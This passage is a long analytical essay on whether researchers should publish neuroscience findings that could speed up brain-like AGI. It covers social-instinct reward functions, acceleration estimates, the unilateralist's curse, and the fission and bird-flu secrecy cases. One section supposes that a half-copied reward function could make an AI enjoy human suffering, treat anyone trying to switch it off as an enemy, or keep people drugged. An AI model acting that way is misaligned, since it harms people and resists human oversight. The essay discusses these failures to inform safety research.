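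Suppose Zoe is your bullying boss. One circuit uses what you see to predict that you will feel stressed, because meetings with her are unpleasant. A separate circuit uses the cortex's model of feelings and responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem therefore gets both signals and can treat them differently.

The mechanisms differ in how much an explanation of them would give away:

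| Mechanism | What it reveals about learning | Likely help to an AGI builder |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors | Nothing, because they don't learn | Very little, since software already recognises faces far better |
| Circuits that predict innate reactions | They learn by reducing the gap between prediction and outcome | Very little, since this is ordinary supervised learning |
| Control of attention and learning speed | Which experiences the brain learns from, and when | Possibly significant if someone works out the details |
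| Reading other people's feelings | The cortex can fill in one part of a situation from the rest | Little, unless the explanation covers how the cortex does it |

The control of learning is the most worrying case. The April *NeuroAI and Beyond* roadmap lists the brain's chemical control of learning among the principles it recommends engineers copy. Byrnes guesses that acetylcholine, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other, is involved, but says he doesn't know the details. An experiment that revealed those details would help explain the social instincts and might also show engineers how to make an AI learn more selectively.

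On the other hand, the steering subsystem can use only a small part of the information in the cortex. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has no circuits for saxophones. It can use signals about things like pain, arousal or goosebumps, whose meaning is innate. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can react to what another person seems to feel, but not directly to what that person sees or thinks. A scientist could therefore describe how the steering subsystem responds to a signal such as "this person seems to be in pain" without knowing how the cortex produced it.

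Byrnes's sketch is evidence that the drives can be studied without revealing the learning algorithm. He assumes that the cortex learns to predict its inputs but doesn't say what algorithm it uses. He is very confident about the detectors and the prediction circuits, fairly confident about attention and the reading of feelings, and much less sure about how any particular instinct works. However, the real mechanism may depend on features of the learning algorithm that he has left out. One reader suggested that it might involve a way of learning from very few examples, which AI companies would very much want.

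Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it sings the song it has learned without correcting itself.

The robot mice had a fixed reward for cheese, but a songbird's rewards could not be written as a fixed list. A scientist describing its reward function would have to say that the bird stores a song, compares its own notes with it and stops comparing them at certain times, but would not have to explain how its brain forms the memory. The reward function can therefore still be described separately from the learning algorithm, though the two are less cleanly separated than in a computer program.

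### Marblestone's case for evolved cost functions

Marblestone offers the best reason to think that knowledge of the drives would itself help people build more capable AI. To train an AI, engineers need an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal. The training signal is often a cost function, which measures how badly the system is doing. In his essay for Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

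Patel asked Marblestone how people learn so much from so little data compared with LLMs. Marblestone said he didn't know but had a hunch. AI researchers like mathematically simple cost functions, such as one that scores how well a system predicts the next word. But evolution may have produced something more like a school curriculum, with different cost functions for different areas of the brain, switched on at different stages of development.

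Patel thought this could explain how a genome of only about 3 gigabytes can produce a human mind. A cost function may need only a line of code, so a genome could hold a thousand of them in very little space. The cortex would then learn most of what an adult knows.

If Marblestone is right, scientists who worked out this curriculum might discover how to train an AI on far less data. They would find much of the curriculum in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions that Byrnes wants people to study.

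His essay gives an example of what an innate lesson might look like. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and two colleagues published a computer model of how infants could learn to recognise hands. The model starts with an innate detector for events where one object moves another. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector can label hands without a teacher. Infants also have an innate tendency to look at faces, and people usually look at what their hands are doing, so a child can use hands to learn where other people are looking. That helps the child attend to the same things as a parent, imitate the parent and work out what the parent is thinking.

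An engineer could use a sequence like this to help a robot learn by watching people. The sequence would be both a social drive and a capability insight.

In the interview, however, Marblestone largely agrees with Byrnes about what an AGI would need. He summarises Byrnes's view as being that making something smart takes far fewer drives than giving it human-like ethics. He mentions curiosity and an interest in other people, and calls the list "pretty minimal". He adds that an AI already trained on large amounts of text may need even less, since LLMs learned language without eye contact. On this view, most of the reasons for studying the steering subsystem concern safety.

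His positions are compatible if some innate signals determine what an adult wants, such as to comfort a friend or punish a cheat, while others determine what a child learns and how quickly. Marblestone's hunch about data mainly concerns the signals that help a child learn, whereas Byrnes's main project is about the ones that make an adult care. If a paper explained only why people feel compassion, Marblestone's hunch would give little reason to keep it private.

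Some drives may both shape what people want and help them learn, though. Byrnes thinks the brainstem detects eye contact and that this helps explain why people want others to admire them. Marblestone thinks eye contact helps children learn from adults. A full account of how the brain responds to eye contact might therefore help engineers understand why people seek approval, but also help them build machines that learn faster from human teachers.

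The interview also raises a possibility that would weaken the argument from sociopaths. Marblestone suspects that mice and humans have fairly similar cortexes, and that human language may have depended partly on new links between the cortex and the social instincts. Patel suggested that social learning made a larger cortex worth having, since a person who listens to an elder can learn to make a spear without inventing one. If so, the social instincts helped humans become capable as a group, even though an individual without compassion can still be clever. A sociopath benefits from thousands of years of other people's cooperation. An AGI could do the same by reading what people have written, so this history doesn't show that an AGI would need the instincts itself.

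LLMs are evidence against the strongest form of Marblestone's idea. They became very capable with a simple cost function and an enormous amount of text, so a powerful AI evidently doesn't need a detailed curriculum of innate drives. A curriculum could still make training much cheaper, which especially matters to Byrnes because he fears an AGI that thousands of groups could afford to build.

### A half-understood reward function

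Publishing how the social instincts work could also do harm without making any AI more capable, as the reader who questioned Byrnes feared. A developer might copy the published reward function and produce an AI with a warped version of human concern.

Byrnes's own theory shows how that could happen. He proposes a circuit that produces both compassion and spite. It responds to how another person seems to feel, to whether that person counts as a friend or an enemy, and to how important the encounter seems. In simplified form:

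social reward = friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure × importance

Suppose Zoe is in pain, so her pleasure is −0.8, and the importance is 1. If friendliness is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × −0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and her pain is unpleasant for you. If friendliness is −0.5, the reward is +0.4, and you enjoy her pain.

A developer who copied this rule and made a mistake in the friendliness term could build an AI that enjoys human suffering. Byrnes has published little about how the brain calculates that term. He suggests that people who bring us good things tend to become friends, but he expects many other circuits to contribute to the calculation. An AI with only this part of the rule might come to treat anyone who tried to switch it off as an enemy.

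The developer could remove the spite by fixing friendliness at a positive value. The AI would then want people to seem pleased, and it might decide that the easiest way to achieve this was to keep them drugged. Humans with the same instinct rarely do this to their friends, perhaps because other drives restrain them or because their friends could object. A developer who had copied only one circuit might not know which explanation is right.

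Experience matters as well. According to Byrnes, the same circuit can make people feel compassion or crave admiration, depending on when it is active. When someone looks you in the eye, they are usually thinking about you, so a person who reacts mostly to eye contact learns to care about being liked. A person who also reacts to strangers in the distance learns to care more about how others feel in general. If he is right, an AI that met people only when they spoke to it might become desperate for approval and care little about their welfare.

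*Two paths forward*, another post in Byrnes's series, treats an AGI with human-like social instincts as one of two broad routes to safety. But Byrnes doesn't think a reward function is enough on its own. He also rejects the idea that people could make an AGI safe just by raising it in a loving family. What an agent comes to want depends on its reward function, learning algorithm and experience together.

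His answer to the reader depends on what would happen if nobody worked out the social instincts. Some people expect an AGI would then have goals unrelated to people, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in misery. If they were right, publishing half of a human-like reward function could make the worst outcomes more likely.

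Byrnes replied that the risk of an AGI with a distorted concern for people exists whether or not he publishes, because programmers have obvious ways to give an AGI motives loosely related to human values. Current practice supports him to some extent, because AI companies already train their models on people's judgements of their answers. But his reply is more convincing as a defence of publishing a nearly complete account of the instincts than of publishing a fragment. Programmers who know how compassion works, but not what turns it into spite, may overestimate their control over an AGI's motives.

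This makes it harder for Byrnes to carry out his plan of leaving out whatever reveals too much about the learning algorithm. A developer might need the missing part to copy the instinct correctly. For example, if he left out how the brain controls the speed of learning, a developer might build an AI that attaches its compassion to the wrong things. Byrnes would then have to choose between publishing a capability insight, publishing an incomplete reward function and publishing neither.

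## How much would a published brain insight speed up AGI?

Whether a researcher should hold back a finding about the brain's learning algorithm depends partly on how much sooner AGI would arrive if it were published. Secrecy is hardly worth the trouble if the difference is a few hours, but a paper that brought AGI forward by two years would need to do a great deal of good to make up for it.

### A simple estimate

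A researcher can roughly estimate the counterfactual acceleration by multiplying three numbers:

expected acceleration = chance the idea is right × chance that capable people act on it × years until someone else would have published it

Nobody has measured these numbers for a finding about the brain, so the cases here are only illustrations. A speculative theory about one layer of the cortex might have a 5 percent chance of being right and a 20 percent chance of reaching people who can and do build on it. If someone else would have published it three years later, the expected acceleration is 0.05 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.03 years, or about 11 days. For a learning rule that is backed by careful experiments and published with working code by a well-known researcher, both chances might be 50 percent. With the same three-year wait, the expected acceleration is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 years, or nine months.

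For comparison, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI improving itself.

The 11 days are an average over a 99 percent chance that publishing the speculative theory changes nothing and a 1 percent chance that it saves AGI builders three years. If 33 researchers each published a theory like this, and the effects simply added up, they would together bring AGI forward by about a year on average, even though any one of them might reasonably ignore the risk. Leake has this kind of sum in mind when she refuses to excuse papers with small effects.

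Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the answer, so the number that matters most is the one the researcher knows least about.

| Illustration | Chance it is right | Chance people act on it | Wait for someone else | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative theory | 5% | 20% | 3 years | 11 days |
| Well-supported rule | 50% | 50% | 3 years | 9 months |
| Well-supported rule, with a rival close behind | 50% | 50% | 1 month | 8 days |
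| Speculative theory that nobody else would think of for decades | 5% | 20% | 30 years | 110 days |

The well-supported rule speeds up AGI 25 times as much as the speculative theory, mostly because it is ten times as likely to be right. Once an idea has a 50% chance of being right, though, further evidence for it can at most double the estimated speedup. For a well-supported finding, the wait matters most because it can range from weeks to decades.

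The wait depends on how many people are looking. If an idea takes one researcher 30 years to find on average, ten researchers would need about three years, and a hundred would need less than four months. Thousands of scientists study the cortex, but most of them aren't trying to build AI, so the wait may not be as short as their number suggests.

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, alignment researcher Charlie Steiner guesses that someone who studies robustness with AGI in mind is competing with only about ten people, even though he estimates that roughly 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment. He notes that only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with the robustness of deep learning, and that most of those were about present-day products. He offers no data for the estimate of ten, but the same reasoning applies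 to people who want to turn a theory of the cortex into working AI.

### Pieces that are useless alone

The simple product is correct only if getting an idea three years sooner gets builders to AGI three years sooner. This happens only if the idea is all they are waiting for. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need several discoveries that are of little use separately.

Suppose brain-like AGI needs three discoveries, A, B and C, which researchers would normally publish in 2030, 2034 and 2040, and builders finish it as soon as they have all three. AGI then arrives in 2040. Publishing B three years early has no effect, because the builders still lack C. Publishing C three years early moves AGI to 2037. Publishing C ten years early moves it only to 2034, because the builders don't have B until then.

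Now suppose B and C are both due in 2040. Publishing only one of them in 2037 would not speed up AGI, but publishing both would bring it forward by three years. Two researchers could each conclude, correctly, that their own paper would do no harm if the other didn't publish, and together they could cause the three-year speedup. If both ideas were certain to be right and to attract builders, the simple formula would give three years for each paper and six for the pair.

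Discoveries also help people make other discoveries. Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where players unlock a technology faster if they already have the ones that lead to it. If publishing B early helped someone find C in 2038, it would bring AGI forward by two years even though B was never the missing piece. He worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5 percent better than about research that helps unlock an entirely new capability, as a theory of how the cortex learns could.

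A researcher with one of the insights needed for brain-like AGI therefore can't reliably estimate how much publishing it would speed up AGI using the three numbers alone. They also need some idea of which other insights are missing, who is likely to find them, and when.

### Will someone else publish it anyway?

Byrnes has a decision rule that needs less arithmetic. He asks whether AI developers will work out the idea and publish it before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If so, he thinks it may make sense for the researcher to keep the idea private and work on something else until they publish it, even if the idea has some value for safety.

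If an idea is coming out anyway, that is a reason to wait, although people often conclude that they may as well be the ones to publish it. Safety researchers will get the idea either way, and they lose only time by waiting. The person who waits can usually find other alignment work to do.

If nobody else will publish the idea in time, withholding it would leave safety researchers without it. The rule doesn't settle that case, so the researcher has to weigh the benefit of publishing against the harm.

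The rule gives the wrong answer if the researcher correctly predicts that developers will find the idea but wrongly assumes that they will publish it. AI companies have good commercial reasons not to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much they hold back. Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI systems, see inside the company, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. If a safety researcher waits for a company like this to publish the cortex's learning rule, it might never do so.

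The rule can also fail if the idea comes out too late. Suppose developers publish the missing idea two years before brain-like AI outperforms people, which is about the most warning Byrnes expects. Safety researchers who need three years to use it would not have enough time, even though it was published before transformative AI.

The size of the risk also matters, and the rule leaves it out. Suppose safety researchers would certainly use the idea if it were right. Publishing the speculative theory would then give them an average head start of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years, or 55 days, and bring AGI 11 days sooner. Publishing the well-supported rule would give them 18 months and bring AGI nine months sooner. In each case, the time lost before AGI is the head start multiplied by the chance that capable people act on the idea. The time lost can't simply be subtracted from the head start, because a head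 start on one problem is worth less than extra time for the whole field. Still, waiting can do more harm than publishing if an idea matters a lot for safety and AI builders would probably ignore it. Byrnes would presumably reply that details of the cortical algorithm matter very little for safety.

Finally, if everyone who could publish an idea holds back because they are sure someone else will publish it, that forecast will be wrong and nobody will. Byrnes would be pleased if the cortical algorithm went unpublished this way, but the same outcome would be a loss if safety researchers needed the idea.

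### What neuroscience has given AI

The best-known example of brain research helping AI is the convolutional network. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to small parts of what the cat sees, and that many respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network whose layers imitated this arrangement. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. But convolutional networks took over image recognition only after 2012, when one called AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin.

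If Hubel and Wiesel had published their experiments on cats three years later, AlexNet would probably have appeared at about the same time, because it also needed fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs, which came half a century after the experiments. The neuroscience was right and capable people acted on it, so simply multiplying those two factors would give a large acceleration, which is probably an overestimate.

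Experience replay, in which an agent stores its experiences and learns from them again later, is a weaker example. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described it by 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of the hippocampus replaying recent experiences in sleeping rats. DeepMind used the method in 2013 in a program that learned to play Atari games. People often describe it as an idea taken from the hippocampus, and the biology may have encouraged DeepMind to try it, but engineers already had the method.

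With dopamine, much of the influence ran from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the prediction-error method of learning in the 1980s, drawing partly on psychologists' experiments with animals. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used their mathematics to explain recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. In 2020, researchers from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine cells in mice seem to predict a range of possible rewards instead of a single average. AI researchers had introduced a learning method based on the same idea three years earlier.

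None of this history involves a discovery as important as the cortex's main learning algorithm, so it is a poor guide to how much such a discovery would speed up AGI. It does show how easily people later overstate the brain's influence on AI. A researcher who relies on popular accounts of this history will overestimate the danger of publishing a typical paper.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

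A more recent case, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has been tested in experiments. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published it in June 2025. HRM is a small network with 27 million adjustable connection strengths. It has two modules, a slow planner and a fast worker, which Sapient modelled on the way the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. The modules take turns updating a shared internal state, and then the network proposes an answer. An outer loop feeds the output back in so that the network can improve its answer, and the network also learns when to stop.

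Sapient reported that its model, HRM, scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Posts about the result drew more than 4 million views. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then checked HRM on hidden puzzles and reported a score of 32 percent in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

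A score of 32 percent was impressive for such a small network, so ARC Prize ran an ablation to find out which part was responsible. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the score changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | The score stayed within about 5 points, without any tuning |
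| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | The score rose by 13 points |
| Use eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | The score doubled |
| Leave out the extra puzzles and train only on examples from the test puzzles | The score was 31 percent instead of 41 |

When ARC Prize ran the outer loop only once, a transformer, the standard network design behind LLMs, did as well as the brain-inspired modules. With more passes, the modules did slightly better, but they also used more computing power, which may explain some of the gap. Most of the performance came from the outer loop. ARC Prize points out that this loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an existing AI design, though it could also be called brain-like because brains contain many feedback loops.

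Later work supports the ablation. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model. This model has a single network about a quarter the size of HRM and scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the division into two modules as irrelevant to how HRM reasons. In that paper, a combination of other changes raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 percent.

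HRM therefore counts against the view that copying the brain is a quick way to better AI. But it exposes a weakness in the simple product, which treats a wrong idea as harmless. The brain-inspired part of HRM contributed little, yet the paper attracted so much attention that other researchers took the model apart, kept what worked and built a smaller, better one. A mistaken theory of the cortex could speed up AI in the same way. The harm here was slight, since HRM can only attempt puzzles it was trained on.

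The clearest recent cases on the other side are the speech and language models that improved after researchers fine-tuned them on brain recordings. The improvement came from data about what the brain has learned, so it is not evidence about how the brain learns.

### How much can one algorithm matter?

The danger of a new learning rule also depends on how much AI progress comes from better algorithms. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less computation than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

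Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. According to Faisal, they were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of overall capability. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning afterwards, so a better training method can raise capability a great deal even when the underlying network hardly improves.

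An efficiency gain can be converted into time. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. If a new idea cuts the requirement by a factor of g, it is worth

ln g ÷ ln 6 years

of ordinary progress. An idea that halves the requirement is worth nearly five months, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth about 15. This sets a rough upper limit. Even if nobody else would have thought of the halving idea for 30 years, developers would have reached the same ability by other means within five months, or sooner if they also bought more chips.

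Only part of this progress resembles what a brain researcher might discover. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes warned that he was no expert but estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, had increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributed much of the rest to better data, engineering for particular chips and new kinds of training. Kaplan knows far more about how companies train current models, but the two don't necessarily disagree, because Kaplan counts reinforcement learning as an algorithmic gain and Byrnes puts it in a separate category.

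An experiment gave results in line with Byrnes's estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help little, or even do harm, until the training run is large. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated the contribution of better models. An engineer who tried the cortex's rule on a small network could likewise underestimate it and give up, which would lower the chance that anyone acts on the neuroscience paper.

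The average improvement may be a bad guide to the one Byrnes fears. He thinks the transformer made a huge difference when it replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018, and that its advantage has grown with model size. Most later changes to the learning algorithm were tiny by comparison. He expects the cortical algorithm to be at least as big a change. It would need very little computing power and not depend on training data for its abilities, so builders could test and improve it quickly. If he is right, the upper limit from the efficiency formula doesn't apply, because the discovery would start a new line of progress instead of speeding up the existing one.

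### When AI systems do the research

All three numbers in the simple product were easier to guess when only people did AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

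People disagree about how much of this is due to AI. METR's estimate is 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50 percent, because the company also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

and labour includes work done by AI. Doubling the labour alone raises the rate of progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling both doubles the rate. On this model, extra AI researchers bring diminishing returns if computing power stays the same: ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A shortage of computing power might slow the search for a brain-like algorithm less, if Byrnes is right that such an algorithm runs on cheap hardware.

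Faster research shortens the time until somebody else finds a withheld idea. If it halves the three-year wait, publishing the speculative theory brings AGI forward by five or six days instead of 11, and publishing the well-supported rule by four and a half months instead of nine. The wait could soon shrink further. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

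But AI systems may also make it more likely that somebody acts on an obscure paper, because they can search the literature and test its ideas in code. Suppose this raises the chance of action from 20 to 60 percent, while automation shortens the wait from three years to one. The speculative theory still brings AGI forward by 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.03 years, the same 11 days as before. Whether automation makes publishing more or less dangerous depends on which of these two numbers changes by the larger factor, and nobody knows which will.

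It could also make isolated pieces more dangerous. In the example with three discoveries, publishing B in 2031 was harmless because C was still nine years away. If AI systems could find C soon after reading B, the same paper would matter a great deal. The figures from Anthropic are only indirect evidence that AI systems could do this, because those figures describe AI research, where a program can often test an idea by running it. Neuroscientists need animals and months of recordings to learn whether the cortex uses a certain rule, but an AGI builder only needs to know whether the rule works in a machine.

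Withholding an idea that can be worked out from public papers will probably soon achieve little, because someone's AI system may work it out too. A new measurement from a living brain is harder to replace. The researcher who made it may still be years ahead of everyone else, so the decision to publish it matters more.

Automation also complicates Byrnes's rule. More ideas will probably turn up before transformative AI, which is a reason to wait more often. But many will turn up inside companies that don't publish them.

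### If language models get there first

All these estimates assume that a brain-like AGI would be the first general AI. If LLM-based systems become general AI in 2032 and a brain-like AGI would otherwise arrive in 2040, a paper that brings the brain-like AGI forward to 2037 does not make general AI arrive sooner. If the brain-like AGI would otherwise arrive in 2033, the same three-year gain would make general AI arrive in 2030 instead of 2032.

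A researcher can allow for this by multiplying the earlier answers by the chance that LLMs won't reach general AI first. If that chance is 20 percent, publishing the speculative theory brings general AI forward by about two days instead of 11, and publishing the well-supported rule brings it forward by about eight weeks instead of nine months. Byrnes would use a much higher figure, because he doubts that LLMs will ever reach general AI.

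Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured how well 13 OpenAI LLMs predict text from a fixed collection that none of them trained on. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why.

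Some of the hazard would remain even if LLMs reached AGI before brain-like systems did. A learning rule from the cortex might improve LLMs, for example by letting them learn from less text. The efficiency formula would then apply, and the discovery would probably speed up AGI by months at most.

A general AI built on LLMs might later build a brain-like successor. Byrnes would regard that as a new danger, since he expects a brain-like AGI to behave much worse than LLMs. But by then a human researcher's earlier paper would matter much less, because an AI capable of building the successor could probably work out the learning rule itself.

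## Does withholding research work?

Keeping a finding about the cortex private slows AGI builders only until someone else publishes it. A researcher working alone controls whether it is published, but once colleagues or a rival laboratory have the same finding, any of them can publish it, and the others can't reverse that.

### The least cautious person decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine cases where any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for the world and judge equally carefully, their judgements differ, and whoever thinks most highly of the step will take it. The least cautious holder of a secret therefore decides for the whole group, a problem Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

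As in Conjecture's calculation about leaks, small individual risks add up. If each of N people independently has probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose ten people know the cortical learning rule and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. With fifty people who each have only a 5 percent chance, it is 92 percent. If each of the ten had that 10 percent chance every year, the secret would last about a year and a half on average. With two people, it would last just over five years.

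The chance p that a person mistakes a harmful publication for a good one depends on how harmful it would be. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, p is 16 percent. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50 percent.

Real colleagues often share training and arguments, so their judgments aren't independent. They tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that one of them will publish when the others wouldn't. If all ten always agreed, the chance of release would be only 10 percent. On the other hand, everyone in the model acts for the common good. A real scientist who needs a job, or fears that a rival will publish first, may publish a finding despite suspecting that it is harmful.

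Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people involved can talk the decision over, but explaining a dangerous finding to more people means more people could release it. If they can't consult one another, each can demand stronger reasons before acting, assuming that everyone else may have decided against it. In an example where good and bad ideas are equally common, each person should publish only if the benefit seems greater than 0.54 on the same scale when there are two people, or greater than 1 when there are four, though few people could put such numbers on a real decision.

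The group can also agree on who decides. It can follow an existing institution, hold a majority vote or even use an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member choose. Members can disagree with the decision as long as they obey it. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and publish only if the majority would probably approve.

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Most neuroscientists who study the cortex would presumably vote to publish a new learning rule, and many alignment researchers would vote against it. A vote among people able to publish also leaves out anyone who gave up that ability because they thought the work was dangerous. It would exclude Byrnes, for example, who avoids the details of the cortical algorithm.

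Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite danger. If ten people must all agree to publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the group will block a useful paper 65 percent of the time. Conjecture accepted this risk when it required every member of a project to approve a release. A majority vote prevents one overcautious or reckless person from deciding alone.

Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that science now rewards being first, so scientists may need less encouragement to act alone than before the Enlightenment.

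### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep measurements of these neutrons from Nazi Germany. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews.

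In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, and promised to cable if the Americans decided on secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the idea with "Nuts!" But in March, after experiments at Columbia showed that each fission released about two neutrons, Fermi accepted the majority's wish. The group asked the journal Physical Review to delay publishing their papers. A laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists supported the plan.

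Joliot's team had heard nothing more from Szilard and had published its own discovery of the neutrons in mid-March. When asked by telegram to hold back further results, the team had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French also doubted that every laboratory would comply, and if others published first, the team might lose funding for its work on nuclear power. A mistaken press report also suggested that an American team had already announced the main result.

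On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. The Columbia group then released its papers, which it had held for only a few weeks. Joliot's next paper, which estimated three to four neutrons per fission, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. By then the war had stopped fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany from publishing, and Szilard persuaded American colleagues one by one to withhold their work. He withheld his own paper on how a reactor could work. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him too. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor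 could produce the element later named plutonium.

In June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. Other scientists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to win support for a committee that screened papers for American journals. Editors sent him doubtful papers, and he circulated them to the other members for a decision. He expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates. The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls this voluntary arrangement very successful and says it was still nominally in force in June 1945.

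The effect may have been large. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy hydrogen and never obtained enough. Fermi's measurement would have exposed their mistake. Weart says publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, since even a working German reactor would have been a long way from a bomb. The case also shows how much a group can lose without outside correction, which safety researchers give up when they work in secret.

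Withholding research can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he warned Stalin that other countries were probably working on a bomb. Support for secrecy also did not outlast the war. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the former bomb scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept."

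### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The US government asked one of its advisory panels, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the papers.

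On 21 November the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals and authors agreed anyway, though *Science* wanted the government to provide a written plan for sharing the withheld details with responsible scientists.

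The redaction plan could not be carried out. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) quotes a board member who said that no agency was willing to take on the job and that no good international system existed. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws were also obstacles. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where poultry farmers faced ruin, saw redaction as a refusal to share information. The board had to choose between full publication and none.

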